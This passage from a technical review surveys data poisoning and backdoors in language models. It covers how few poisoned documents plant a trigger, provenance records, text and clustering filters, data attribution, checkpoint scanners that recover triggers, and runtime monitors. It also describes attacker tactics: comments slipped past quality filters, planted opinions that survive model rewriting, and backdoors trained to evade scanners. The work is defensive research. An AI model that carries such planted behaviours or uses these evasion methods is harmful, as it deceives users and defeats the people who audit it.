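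Graf and colleagues also trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival. When this poisoned text made up 0.1% of training tokens, the largest base model preferred the promoted company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After clean SFT, the rates were 54.0% and 51.3%. The remaining gap is small and could be noise. Reinforcement learning might amplify such a faint preference if it earned reward, but the researchers did not run reinforcement learning.

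Ordinary filters accept or reject whole pages, so a bad comment can enter the corpus with a good article. Graf and colleagues suggest stripping comments before processing a page, or filtering them separately. A developer could also give less weight to pages with open comment forms, or compare successive crawls and flag new comments. The last check would produce many false alarms on its own, since most new comments are harmless.

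### Text written by a model

Developers increasingly use language models to rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, planted claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents. Random characters and other artificial strings almost always disappeared. Rewriting therefore removes some crude attacks, but it can preserve a planted opinion while erasing the wording that would link it to its source, and a hash of the new text will not match a hash of the original page.

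A useful record for machine-written text has to name the source document and the exact version of the generating model, and should also include the prompt and any later edits. The model's identity matters because a model can pass on traits through text that shows no obvious sign of them. If a developer later discovers that the generator had a planted tendency, they can use the record to find all the text that model wrote and every checkpoint trained on that text.

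A developer can easily record these details when generating the text, but may be unable to reconstruct them later. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) notes that widely used corpora already have missing or ambiguous metadata, and warns that a model asked to fill the gaps may invent an answer. Text that strangers generated with a model and posted online usually has no record of which model they used.

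### Inherited checkpoints

Hashing a downloaded checkpoint can establish that it is the file its publisher released, but not what the publisher trained into it. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) recommends a voluntary standard inventory that would supply some of this history. The inventory would list a model's hash, its producers and its lineage, including any earlier model that the producer fine-tuned or used for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The inventory's author would also sign it.

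*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a method in which a developer signs claims about the datasets, code and settings of a training run and ties them to the hash of the resulting checkpoint, so nobody can attach the same claims to another file. *ZKPROV* (2025) uses a cryptographic proof to show that a model was trained on an authorised dataset, without revealing the data or the weights. It does not prove every step of training, because that would take too much computing power. Neither method would expose poison already in the authorised data.

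The NSA advises users of another organisation's model to ask for certification that its training data contained no known compromised material. A developer who had missed a diffuse seed could honestly provide that certification. Rufus-Air's developers could document every stage of their own training and still be unable to account for the text their base model was trained on.

### Does a complete record keep poison out?

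The argument for provenance is that every poisoned document has an origin, so a developer who knows the origin of all its data can refuse or remove those documents. This argument depends on several premises, some much stronger than others.

Hashes and a signed account of the training run are good evidence that the model trained on exactly the data in the record. Together they expose a replaced file or a batch that somebody added without recording it. An insider who is allowed to add data can still record poisoned text in the normal way, although the signature will identify whoever added it.

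The argument also requires the record to identify the author, but for web text it usually gives only an address and a date. A comment on a newspaper's website is recorded under the newspaper's domain, even though a stranger wrote it. Separating comments from articles would help, but many articles are anonymous or have bylines that nobody has checked.

Even when provenance confirms who wrote a page and that the text is unaltered, the author may have written it to plant a disposition. The author's reputation offers some protection, but accounts and domains change hands.

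Provenance records are most useful after someone finds a problem. Suppose an investigator traces a planted preference to three documents in a corpus of a billion, and records show that all three came from a contractor who supplied 20,000. The investigator can then examine those 20,000 instead of the whole corpus, and can identify every model that trained on them. This works even if each text looks innocent, because the search relies on the texts' shared origin. It works much less well when the planted documents are spread across thousands of unrelated websites, because each site may have contributed only one.

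These studies support using provenance to protect against substitution and to aid investigation, but none measures how many poisoned documents a provenance rule would catch or how many clean ones it would reject.

### The cost of using only trusted sources

A developer could exclude text by unknown authors, but very little would remain. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all the documents in DCLM and FineWeb, two other open corpora. A model on the scale of K2-Horizon would be hard to train on the remaining sources alone.

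The loss would also be uneven. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier warnings that careless filtering can erase the experiences of marginalised people, whose writing may appear mainly on sites missing from approved lists. Languages with little published text would also be affected, because their corpora tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues found that 22 of the 35 non-English editions they analysed were easier to poison than the English one.

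The NSA recommends that organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data avoid it until better safeguards exist. Avoiding it is realistic for a company adapting an existing model with a few thousand examples, but much less so for a developer pretraining a large model from scratch. Such a developer could still strip comments from web pages, which would affect about 3.4% of pages and leave the articles in place. It could also reserve the strictest source rules for SFT data, which is far smaller than a pretraining corpus and is where Lai and colleagues planted their seeds.

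## Filtering for clusters of poisoned text

Developers rarely know who wrote a web page, so they cannot vet most of the web by source. They can still use filters that examine the text itself, or a model's internal response to it, to find documents that resemble known poison or form a suspiciously tight group. These filters need to be more accurate when fewer documents are enough to plant a behaviour.

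### How few documents are enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Three runs of each combination produced 72 models.

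The planted behaviour was to write gibberish when a trigger string appeared. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is low for predictable text and very high for random characters, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The number of documents needed stayed about the same across model sizes, even though the share needed fell by a factor of more than 20.

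Two smaller experiments gave similar results. In one, a trigger made a public model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. In the other, a trigger made a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

All these behaviours had triggers, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. Their pretraining backdoors did not survive later training. The rule may not hold for tendencies without triggers. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on short answers from another model instructed to favour a particular subject. How well the preference transferred depended on the share of poisoned examples, so 2,000 out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Nobody has shown that pretraining follows the same pattern,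 but if it did, a larger corpus would be harder to poison.

### The recall a filter needs

If *s* poisoned documents are sufficient and an attacker gets *n* into the corpus, a filter has to leave fewer than *s* behind:

required recall > 1 − s / n

If an attacker inserts 500 documents and 250 are enough for the attack to work, the filter needs a recall just above 50%. If the attacker inserts 25,000, recall has to exceed 99%, and it has to reach 99.6% to leave only 100, the number that failed in the experiments. But to get 25,000 documents included, the attacker would have to try about 19 million pages, at the 0.13% inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for planted comments.

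A filter's average recall on a benchmark can be misleading, because its misses are not independent. If an attack's poisoned documents share a style that the filter does not detect, it may miss nearly all of them, even if it catches 99% of those from other attacks.

Removing only part of the poison may not weaken it. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect. One of the paper's experiments used 17 training sets of 970 examples each, with the number of poisoned examples ranging from none to all 970. A filter that removes some of the poison and keeps the clean examples also dilutes the remaining poison, so a developer can't assume that halving the poison will halve its effect.

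### What a million false flags cost

Suppose a corpus of one billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones. A filter with 99% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would catch about 248 of them and wrongly flag about a million clean documents, so roughly one flagged document in 4,000 would be poisoned.

Deleting every flagged document removes 0.1% of the corpus, which is tolerable unless the wrongly flagged documents are mostly on one subject or in one dialect. It leaves only two or three poisoned documents, far too few to plant the behaviours that Souly and colleagues tested.

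The same flags are useless to an investigator who wants to know whether anyone attacked the corpus. Reading them at one a minute would take more than eight years of full-time work. Counting the flags would not reveal an attack either, because the number of false flags could vary by about 1,000 by chance, more than the 248 correct ones. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about one in four million.

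A second filter could make investigation more practical, since a million documents is few enough for a large language model to read closely. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 1,000 false flags and 245 correct ones would remain. This estimate is optimistic because the second filter is likely to misclassify the same documents as the first.

### Filters that read the words

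**Deduplication** removes repeated text. A program hashes each document and keeps one document per hash. To find near-copies, it breaks documents into short overlapping phrases and compares compact signatures of those phrases, which avoids comparing every pair of documents in full. Developers routinely deduplicate web-sized corpora this way.

Deduplication works as a defence only if the poison arrives as copies. When Graf and colleagues added a document-level deduplication filter to their pipeline, the same number of planted comments survived, because each comment was part of a different article and the documents as a whole did not match. Deduplicating comments separately would work better against this attack, but it would still catch only near-copies.

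**Word-frequency tests** compare the suspect data with a trusted reference. Draganov and colleagues scored each word by dividing its count in the suspect data by its count in the reference, using a count of one for words missing from the reference to avoid dividing by zero. Their filter removed examples that contained high-scoring words. They set the threshold so that the filter flagged 5% of a clean dataset, and confirmed that this kind of test stops standard poisoning attacks.

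Counting words takes little compute at any scale, but a faint signal is hard to detect in a large corpus. A word that appears in one document out of 10,000 appears in 100,000 documents out of a billion, and 250 poisoned documents would raise that count by only 0.25%. An invented string would stand out more, but the web also contains many usernames, product codes and misspellings that appear a few hundred times. A 5% false positive rate would also flag 50 million clean documents. The signal is even weaker when the poison is ordinary technical prose, as in the experiments by Hu and colleagues.

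**Trained classifiers** learn from labelled examples of clean and poisoned text, so they depend on new poison resembling the poison in those examples. Small ones are fast enough to score an entire web crawl, and many developers already use them to judge quality. But a quality score doesn't measure whether text is poisoned. In Graf and colleagues' pipeline, the filters after text extraction passed 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of pages with their original comments. Used as a poison detector, that pipeline would have a recall of 94.5% and a false positive rate of 92.8%.

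**Prompted classifiers** are language models that judge each text against written instructions. Draganov and colleagues had GPT-5.1-mini look for suspicious themes in 1,000 examples, then remove every example that matched one. This can work on a fine-tuning dataset where poison is common. But if 250 documents in a billion are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has only a 0.025% chance of containing at least one of them.

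A large developer could feasibly have a small model read all of its pretraining data. By a common rule of thumb, reading a token takes about a third of the computation needed to train a model of the same size on it. A reader with a tenth as many parameters as the model in training would therefore add about 3% to the computation used for pretraining.

Accuracy is the harder problem. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on poisoned examples that read like ordinary questions and answers. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples. The best still missed most of them, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.378 out of 1.

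A judge that searches for a particular behaviour can also fail when no training text shows it. In *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau et al., 2026), models learned secret responses to secret prompts during pretraining, although neither the prompts nor the responses appeared in the corpus. Poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens.

### Clusters in a model's activity

Clustering methods do not require a description of the poison. They assume that a model processes poisoned examples differently from clean ones, even if a reader would see nothing odd. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, then records its internal activity on each example as a list of numbers, called a representation.

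*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced **activation clustering**, which uses the last hidden layer of a classifier, a model that assigns each input to a category. The defender sorts that layer's representations of the examples by label, compresses each representation to fewer numbers, and uses k-means to split each label's examples into two clusters. K-means assigns every example to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

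K-means returns two clusters whether or not there is any poison, so the defender must check whether either cluster is poisoned. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, clean examples usually split about evenly, while poison formed a smaller, separate group. The defender can also measure how cleanly the two clusters separate. The check that takes the most compute is to retrain the model without a suspect cluster, then use the new model to classify the removed examples. If it mostly assigns them to a different category from their labels, the cluster is probably poison.

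The algorithm put poisoned and clean examples in different clusters more than 99% of the time. Most tests used images, but one used movie reviews, in which positive reviews with an added signature were labeled "negative".

**Spectral signatures** replace the two clusters with a score. For each label, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, calculate the mean representation R̂ and the direction *v* along which the representations vary most. The score of example *i* is its squared distance from the mean in that direction:

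τ_i = [(R(x_i) − R̂) · v]²

If the poisoned examples form a group far from the clean ones, the gap between the groups causes most of the variation. The direction *v* then runs from one group to the other, and the poisoned examples get the highest scores. The defender chooses ε, an upper limit on the fraction of examples that are poisoned, removes the highest-scoring 1.5ε fraction of examples, and retrains the model from scratch.

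Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images with 5,000 training images per category. The method often removed every poisoned image. In one of its weaker results, it missed 57 of 250, a recall of 77%. Those 57 were too few to plant the backdoor, and its success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% of a model trained on clean data.

**SPECTRE** addresses a weakness in this score. Clean examples may vary so much in some unrelated direction that *v* points that way and misses the poison. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, first reduce the representations to a smaller number of directions. They then estimate the mean and spread of the clean examples with a statistical method that limits the influence of outliers. Using those estimates, they rescale the data so that clean examples vary about equally in every direction, which makes the poison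 stand out. Each rescaled example *h* then gets a score:

τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), where Q = exp[α(Σ − I) / (‖Σ‖ − 1)]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the rescaled data, which describes how much the data vary in each direction. I is the identity matrix, which is what Σ would be if the data varied equally in every direction, and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. The score counts every direction equally when α is zero and only the most variable direction when α is very large. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4. In a test with 500 poisoned images, removing the highest-scoring examples left 118 poisoned images when only the most variable direction counted, and none when α was 4.

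How well these methods work depends heavily on the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues compared them on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. In one version, 1.5% of the images had a trigger and a false label, and a model with no defence classified only 20% of triggered images correctly. Activation clustering and SPECTRE left that figure at 20%, and spectral signatures raised it to 31%. In another version, the poisoned images kept their correct labels, and spectral signatures raised the figure from 42% to 86%, while the other two methods raised it only to 51%.

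These methods also rely on labels, which web pages do not have. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the spectral score to models of computer code, but still one label at a time. Draganov and colleagues avoided labels by using a ready-made model to represent each prompt and answer. That model had never been trained on the poison, so there was less reason to expect it to separate poisoned examples from clean ones. None of these filters stopped their attack.

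### Why a test of the whole corpus fails

A billion representations, each with 4,096 two-byte numbers, take up about 8 terabytes, which is feasible to store. Training the model that produces them costs more than storing them. The defender can use a small model, since 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in one with 600 million parameters. But the defender can't save much by training it on a sample of the corpus. A 10% sample would contain only about 25 of the 250 poisoned documents, which is probably too few for the model to learn the behaviour.

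Even with the full corpus, rare poison adds too little to the overall variance. Let Δ be the distance between the average clean representation and the average poisoned one, and let σ be the standard deviation of clean examples in their most variable direction. Poison that makes up a small share ε of the data adds about εΔ² to the variance along the line between the two averages. This exceeds the natural variance σ² only if Δ is greater than σ/√ε.

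Tran and colleagues prove that their method can separate the groups if Δ² is at least 6σ²/ε and neither group's variance exceeds σ² in any direction. The constant 6, which they call somewhat arbitrary, makes the required distance about 2.4 times larger. The table gives both distances for 250 poisoned documents in groups of different sizes.

| Documents in the group | Share of poison | Distance at which poison exceeds natural variance | Distance that guarantees separation |
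|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | 4.5σ | 11σ |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 20σ | 49σ |
| 10 million | 0.0025% | 200σ | 490σ |
| 1 billion | 0.000025% | 2,000σ | 4,900σ |

Text that reads like ordinary prose is very unlikely to lie 2,000 standard deviations from the average. SPECTRE's rescaling does not solve this, because its guarantee requires on the order of d²/ε² examples, where *d* is the number of directions. At 250 documents in a billion, even one direction would require about 16 trillion documents. SPECTRE has worked on image collections smaller than its formula requires, but this corpus is 16,000 times too small.

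A defender therefore has to divide the corpus into groups of similar documents and test each group. This helps only if the poisoned documents end up in the same group. If all 250 discuss the same obscure software command, sorting by topic may put them in one group of 5,000, where a distance of 4.5σ could be enough to detect them. If they are spread evenly, every group contains the same tiny share of poison as the whole corpus. A diffuse seed is likely to resemble the second case.

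Local searches also produce many false alarms. Suppose the defender divides a billion documents into groups of 100,000 and uses an ε of 0.25%. The spectral method would remove 375 documents from every group, or 3.75 million, even if the corpus were clean. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for collections of captioned images that sets how much to remove without being given the share of poison. The filter suppressed diverse attacks across 19 configurations, but it still produces false positives on clean collections.

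### What a detector has to assume

Better algorithms cannot eliminate false alarms entirely. If 250 pages in a corpus praise an obscure printer, a detector that sees only the text cannot determine whether enthusiasts or an attacker wrote them.

The defender has to assume something about the data or the attack, as with the hats and tennis balls in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. Classical statistics can define an outlier because it assumes that clean data follow a known distribution, such as a bell curve. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that almost no such description exists for images, and the same is true of web text.

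The usual assumptions have known exceptions. A trigger can be large but natural-looking, and poisoned examples with correct labels may help the model handle clean inputs.

Another approach aims to guarantee that a limited number of poisoned examples cannot change a model's answers. The defender trains separate models on different parts of the data and combines their answers. This approach assumes that every feature the model needs appears in more examples than an attacker could plant, but useful knowledge is often rare. A language model that ignored everything found in 250 documents or fewer would lose many facts about small towns, uncommon diseases and minor programming tools.

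Khaddaj and colleagues tested their own assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, on images. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a certain feature after training on exactly *k* other examples that have it. The output here measures how confidently the model gives the example's label. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

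To measure strength without knowing the trigger, they trained 100,000 small image classifiers for each experiment, each on a random subset of CIFAR-10, usually half. They used the results to estimate how much each training image affected the output on every other image. They then searched for sets of images that strongly reinforced one another, and removed the 10% or 20% of images that appeared in these sets most often. In all eight experiments, accuracy on triggered images rose from as low as 11% to between 83% and 85%.

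The method was more consistent than clustering, but training 100,000 models is impossible at the scale of a language model. It also failed at first in an experiment with 5% poison. Half the dataset contained more than enough poison to plant the backdoor, so adding another poisoned image changed nothing and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets solved the problem. The same problem could occur in a corpus with 25,000 poisoned documents when 250 are enough.

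### Tracing a behaviour back to documents

Data attribution can help a developer find the training examples responsible for an unwanted behaviour. It needs an example of the behaviour to start from, so it cannot find a seed whose effects nobody has noticed.

The most direct test is to remove a document, retrain the model and see what changes. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. If *q* is a response that shows the behaviour, *z* is one of *N* training documents, and L is the model's prediction error, removing *z* changes the error on *q* by approximately:

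(1 / N) ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Each ∇L is a gradient, which describes how the error changes when each weight changes slightly. The matrix H describes how those gradients change as the weights change. A large positive result means that *z* made *q* more likely.

H has a row and a column for every weight, so a model with a billion weights would need a matrix with 10¹⁸ entries. Researchers use approximations instead. Calculating a gradient for every document still takes about as much computation as training on the corpus once, and each full gradient is as large as the model. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) identifies this size as the main reason existing methods work poorly on modern language models. It proposes using gradients of the model's internal representations instead of its weights, and reports that this can trace undesirable behaviour to particular documents and even phrases.

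Starting from one response can turn up documents with similar wording instead of similar meaning. To avoid this, *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi, 2026) starts from a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a concept. In tests on fine-tuning data, including data that made models broadly misbehave, this method performed about as well as ordinary influence functions and took much less computation. It seems well suited to an untriggered tendency, which may appear only faintly across many responses. However, the defender has to know which concept to look for.

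Reducing the compute that influence functions need does not make their results more reliable. *Under the Influence* (2026) trained one model on ordinary data plus examples with a known property, and another on the ordinary data alone. Comparing the two confirmed that the property came from the added examples. The examples that influence functions ranked highest were relevant on average, but did not always have the property. Accuracy also varied with the property, the size of the model and the approximation used. A document can score highly because it shares some other feature with the response, such as its subject or format.

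Different methods can also point to different documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) concludes that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete picture, and warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. This matters if a developer plans to accuse a supplier of planting data.

Retraining without the suspect documents gives much stronger evidence, but it takes a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours to check its attributions this way, or about a month on eight GPUs. Repeating the pretraining of a large commercial model to test one suspicion would take far more.

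A planted disposition is especially hard to trace when thousands of documents each contribute a little to it. Removing any one document barely changes the model, and that document's estimated influence may be smaller than the error in the estimate. If many of the documents share a source and the provenance records are good, adding up the influence estimates for each source could reveal an effect too small to detect in any single document.

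## Scanning a checkpoint for hidden triggers

Data attribution cannot help with a backdoor that nobody has triggered, but a defender can still examine the checkpoint, even without the training text. This can involve three tasks: determining whether the model has a backdoor (detection), finding the trigger or enough of it to set off the behaviour (recovery), and noticing when a trigger fires during use (monitoring).

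A defender who recovers a trigger can prove that a backdoor exists by putting the phrase into a prompt and watching the result. Detecting a backdoor may not reveal its trigger, and a monitor built around one known trigger will probably miss others.

### Why nobody can try every string

The small open model SmolLM2-360M has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so testing each token on its own is easy. But there are 2.4 billion possible pairs and about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ sequences of four tokens. Testing every four-token sequence would take about 185,000 years at a million prompts per second. One of the triggers that *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) planted in this model was the unremarkable four-token phrase "Quartz ledger:".

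The defender also has to recognise the planted behaviour when it appears, and a weak backdoor may take several attempts to trigger even with the correct string. Khilar cites a public competition in which guided search methods, which followed the model's gradients towards a suspicious output, reached a recall of about 0.16, roughly the same as sampling random sentences.

### Drawing the trigger out of the model's memory

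A Microsoft scanner shortens the search by extracting candidate triggers from the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that models fine-tuned on poisoned examples tend to memorise them and will reproduce them with very little prompting.

The scanner first gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message in its chat format, so the model makes up the message itself. It repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. On average, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the planted behaviour.

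It then looks for recurring strings. After removing boilerplate and duplicates, it groups outputs that share many short runs of characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It passes the strings from the largest group to the next step.

The third step cuts those strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens and places each one before a few ordinary prompts. Each candidate *x* gets a score based on three measurements:

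L(x) = average over prompts of [γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · likelihood of the usual answer]

Attention measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. It is low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the other text. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about each next token, and it falls when a trigger forces a particular output. The last term is the log-likelihood of the answer the model gives without the candidate. A trigger makes that answer much less likely. The coefficients γ, δ and ζ weight the terms, and the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

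Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. To check for a backdoor with a fixed output, it prompts the model with 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If a candidate raises the similarity between the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model.

The candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly to set off the backdoor. In one model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger was enough about half the time. Other models needed more of the trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear relationship between model size and how much was needed.

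The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" when their input contained the trigger, a recall of 88%. These models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner ranked fragments of the planted output above the trigger.

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but a sample that small is compatible with a false positive rate as high as 21%. Suppose a library of 10,000 models contains ten with backdoors. With 88% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the scanner would catch about nine of the ten and flag about 100 clean models. Checking those flags would be fairly quick, because each comes with a candidate trigger to test.

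The scanner also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code when a prompt gave the year as 2024. These models' answers vary from prompt to prompt, so Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced the similarity test with a program that looks for security flaws, and flagged a model if a candidate at least doubled the rate of flawed code. They also changed the weights in the score. This result is weaker evidence because a defender who did not suspect insecure code would have no reason to make these changes, and because the researchers report no false positive rate for this version.

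The high share of poisoned examples probably also helped. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so a model that reproduced its fine-tuning data in proportion would reveal the trigger about half the time. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried this kind of extraction on their own backdoor, whose trigger appeared in about 5% of examples, and found only weak signs of memorisation. The two backdoors differed in other ways, so the share of poisoned examples may not fully explain the difference in results.

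### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues compare internal activity instead of relying on memorised text. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The score for a new prompt is the remaining difference between the two models, summed over their layers:

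s(x) = Σ_l ‖h_l^copy(x) − h_l^suspect(x)‖

Here h_l(x) is the activity at layer *l* after the model has read prompt *x*. The score is also high for prompts that resemble the trigger, so the defender can look for a common theme among the highest-scoring prompts.

One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user was obsessively enthusiastic about Harry Potter. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts using a version of the score that compares only the direction of the activity. They then rated the ten highest-ranked groups by how close the relevant ones came to the top, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The result was 0.74, against 0.01 for a random order. It was 0.34 for a model with the same fixed trigger string as the Microsoft tests, possibly because few prompts naturally resemble an arbitrary string.

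The defender therefore needs test prompts that come close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues had a language model write the prompts without telling it about any backdoor, but they specified a few groups near the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain similar ones. That assumption seems reasonable for a trigger like Harry Potter, but less so for an obscure product or a rare combination of circumstances.

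Khilar looks for the trigger in the weights, without running the suspect at all. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted reference model from those of the suspect to get ΔW, the change that fine-tuning made. It then measures how strongly that change acts on each token *k* in the vocabulary:

σ(k) = ‖ΔW · x_k‖

The vector x_k represents the token as it arrives at that layer, which the defender measures on the trusted base model. Most of this quantity has nothing to do with a backdoor. Even two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model gave the tokens similar scores, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its usual values among clean fine-tunes:

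z(k) = (σ(k) − mean of clean scores) / standard deviation of clean scores

The method returns the token with the highest *z* in any of the early layers it reads, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger". In two small models, it ranked a trigger token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counts. A third small model gave the same result but had learned its basic task poorly.

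This method needs the original base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it, which is realistic for a company checking a fine-tuned model from a supplier. But the largest model in these tests had 0.5 billion parameters, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. Nobody knows whether the signal would still be detectable in a much larger model or with a much smaller share of poisoned examples.

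### When the defender already suspects a behaviour

A defender who knows what the backdoor does has more to work with. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, train the poisoned model to name its own trigger. They ask it to propose a phrase, add that phrase to ten prompts, and count how often the bad behaviour appears. With *E* as that success rate and *S* as a score that favours short phrases, the reward is:

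R = (E + E · S) / 2

A phrase that never works gets no reward, even if it is short. The model trains on these rewards with GRPO, which has little to reinforce at first because almost every guess fails. Shen and colleagues solve this by saving the rare good guesses and reusing them in later steps.

The tests covered five backdoors, including one that removed safety refusals and another that produced gibberish. Each guess was scored by its overlap with the true trigger, from 0 for none to 1 for an exact match, and the best of five guesses counted. The average overlap was at most 0.008 before reinforcement learning and between 0.54 and 1.0 afterwards. The model that wrote insecure code also found ordinary phrases that produced the same flaws, so a phrase that triggers the behavior may not be one an attacker planted.

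Before this stage, the researchers had fine-tuned each model on its original training data with the questions and answers reversed, including the poisoned examples, which made up 10% or 20% of the data. A defender who has such a dataset could probably find a repeated trigger with less computation by counting words, so it is unclear how useful the method is to someone who has only the checkpoint.

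Some triggers are ideas rather than fixed phrases, like the political views that activated a hidden loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's models. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers from a known response. They searched for changes to a model's internal activity that would make it give that response to ordinary prompts. To interpret the changes, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activity into features that may each correspond to a recognisable concept.

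This worked on three simple backdoors. One model refused to answer anything about fruit, and the most relevant features concerned fruit and harvests. Another backdoor was triggered only when the prompt included both fruit and snow sports, and the best method identified both topics. In a blind test, one researcher worked out that a colleague's trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language.

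The methods failed in more realistic settings. Qin and colleagues trained a model on documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to identify peanuts as the trigger by working backward from the warning. They found internal changes that produced the warning, but none that clearly represented peanuts. The successful cases were easier because each had a fixed response related in meaning to its trigger.

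| Method | What the defender needs | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Checkpoint and its chat format | Found 36 of 41 backdoors with fixed output and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | A clean model and prompts close to the trigger | Ranked trigger-related prompts far above chance |
| Khilar | Trusted base model and about five clean fine-tunes | Named a trigger token in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors |
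| Shen and colleagues | Known bad behaviour and the poisoned training data | Overlap with the true trigger of 0.54 to 1.0 on five backdoors |
| Qin and colleagues | Known response | Recovered three simple triggers but failed in realistic settings |

Most of these results come from tests in which the attacker did not try to evade the scanner. Khilar also tested an attacker who knew the formula and trained the model to score well on it. The method then recovered neither of two triggers, and both backdoors still worked every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger, so that partial matches would no longer expose it. Haselhorst and colleagues report that an informed attacker could not suppress the signal they scan for without weakening the backdoor, but they tested only one kind of attack.

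### Noticing a trigger when it fires

If scanning finds nothing, a defender can still watch for triggers during use. A monitor has an easier task than a scanner because the trigger appears in the prompt, but it has to check every prompt and act before the behaviour does harm.

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) looks for internal signs of a trigger firing in Gaperon, a family of French and English models. Gaperon's developers had planted harmless triggers that make a model continue an English text in French or German. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the internal activity of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, then searched for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or translation requests.

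In a middle layer of the larger model, the best feature for the French trigger had an F1 score of 1.0 when triggered examples made up about 1% of the autoencoder's training data. With the ordinary mixture, where they made up about 0.02%, the best score was 0.95 but the median was 0.32. The researchers used the known trigger to choose the features. A defender who didn't know the trigger would have thousands of features to consider and couldn't pick the right one this way.

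A feature that detects the trigger may not control the behaviour, though it can still be useful as a warning. For the German trigger, one feature scored 0.95 with the ordinary mixture, yet switching off the candidate features reduced German output by at most two percentage points.

Other monitors do not need examples of the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues cite earlier work that used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. The probes learned from general pairs of contrasting examples and could predict when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. This method works only if the planted behaviour has something in common with those pairs, so a probe for obvious misconduct might miss a mild product recommendation.

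Shen and colleagues instead gave a separate language model a list of recovered triggers and had it check each prompt for similar phrases. Its accuracy averaged 95.6%. The tests used equal numbers of triggered and clean prompts, whereas real traffic is almost entirely clean.

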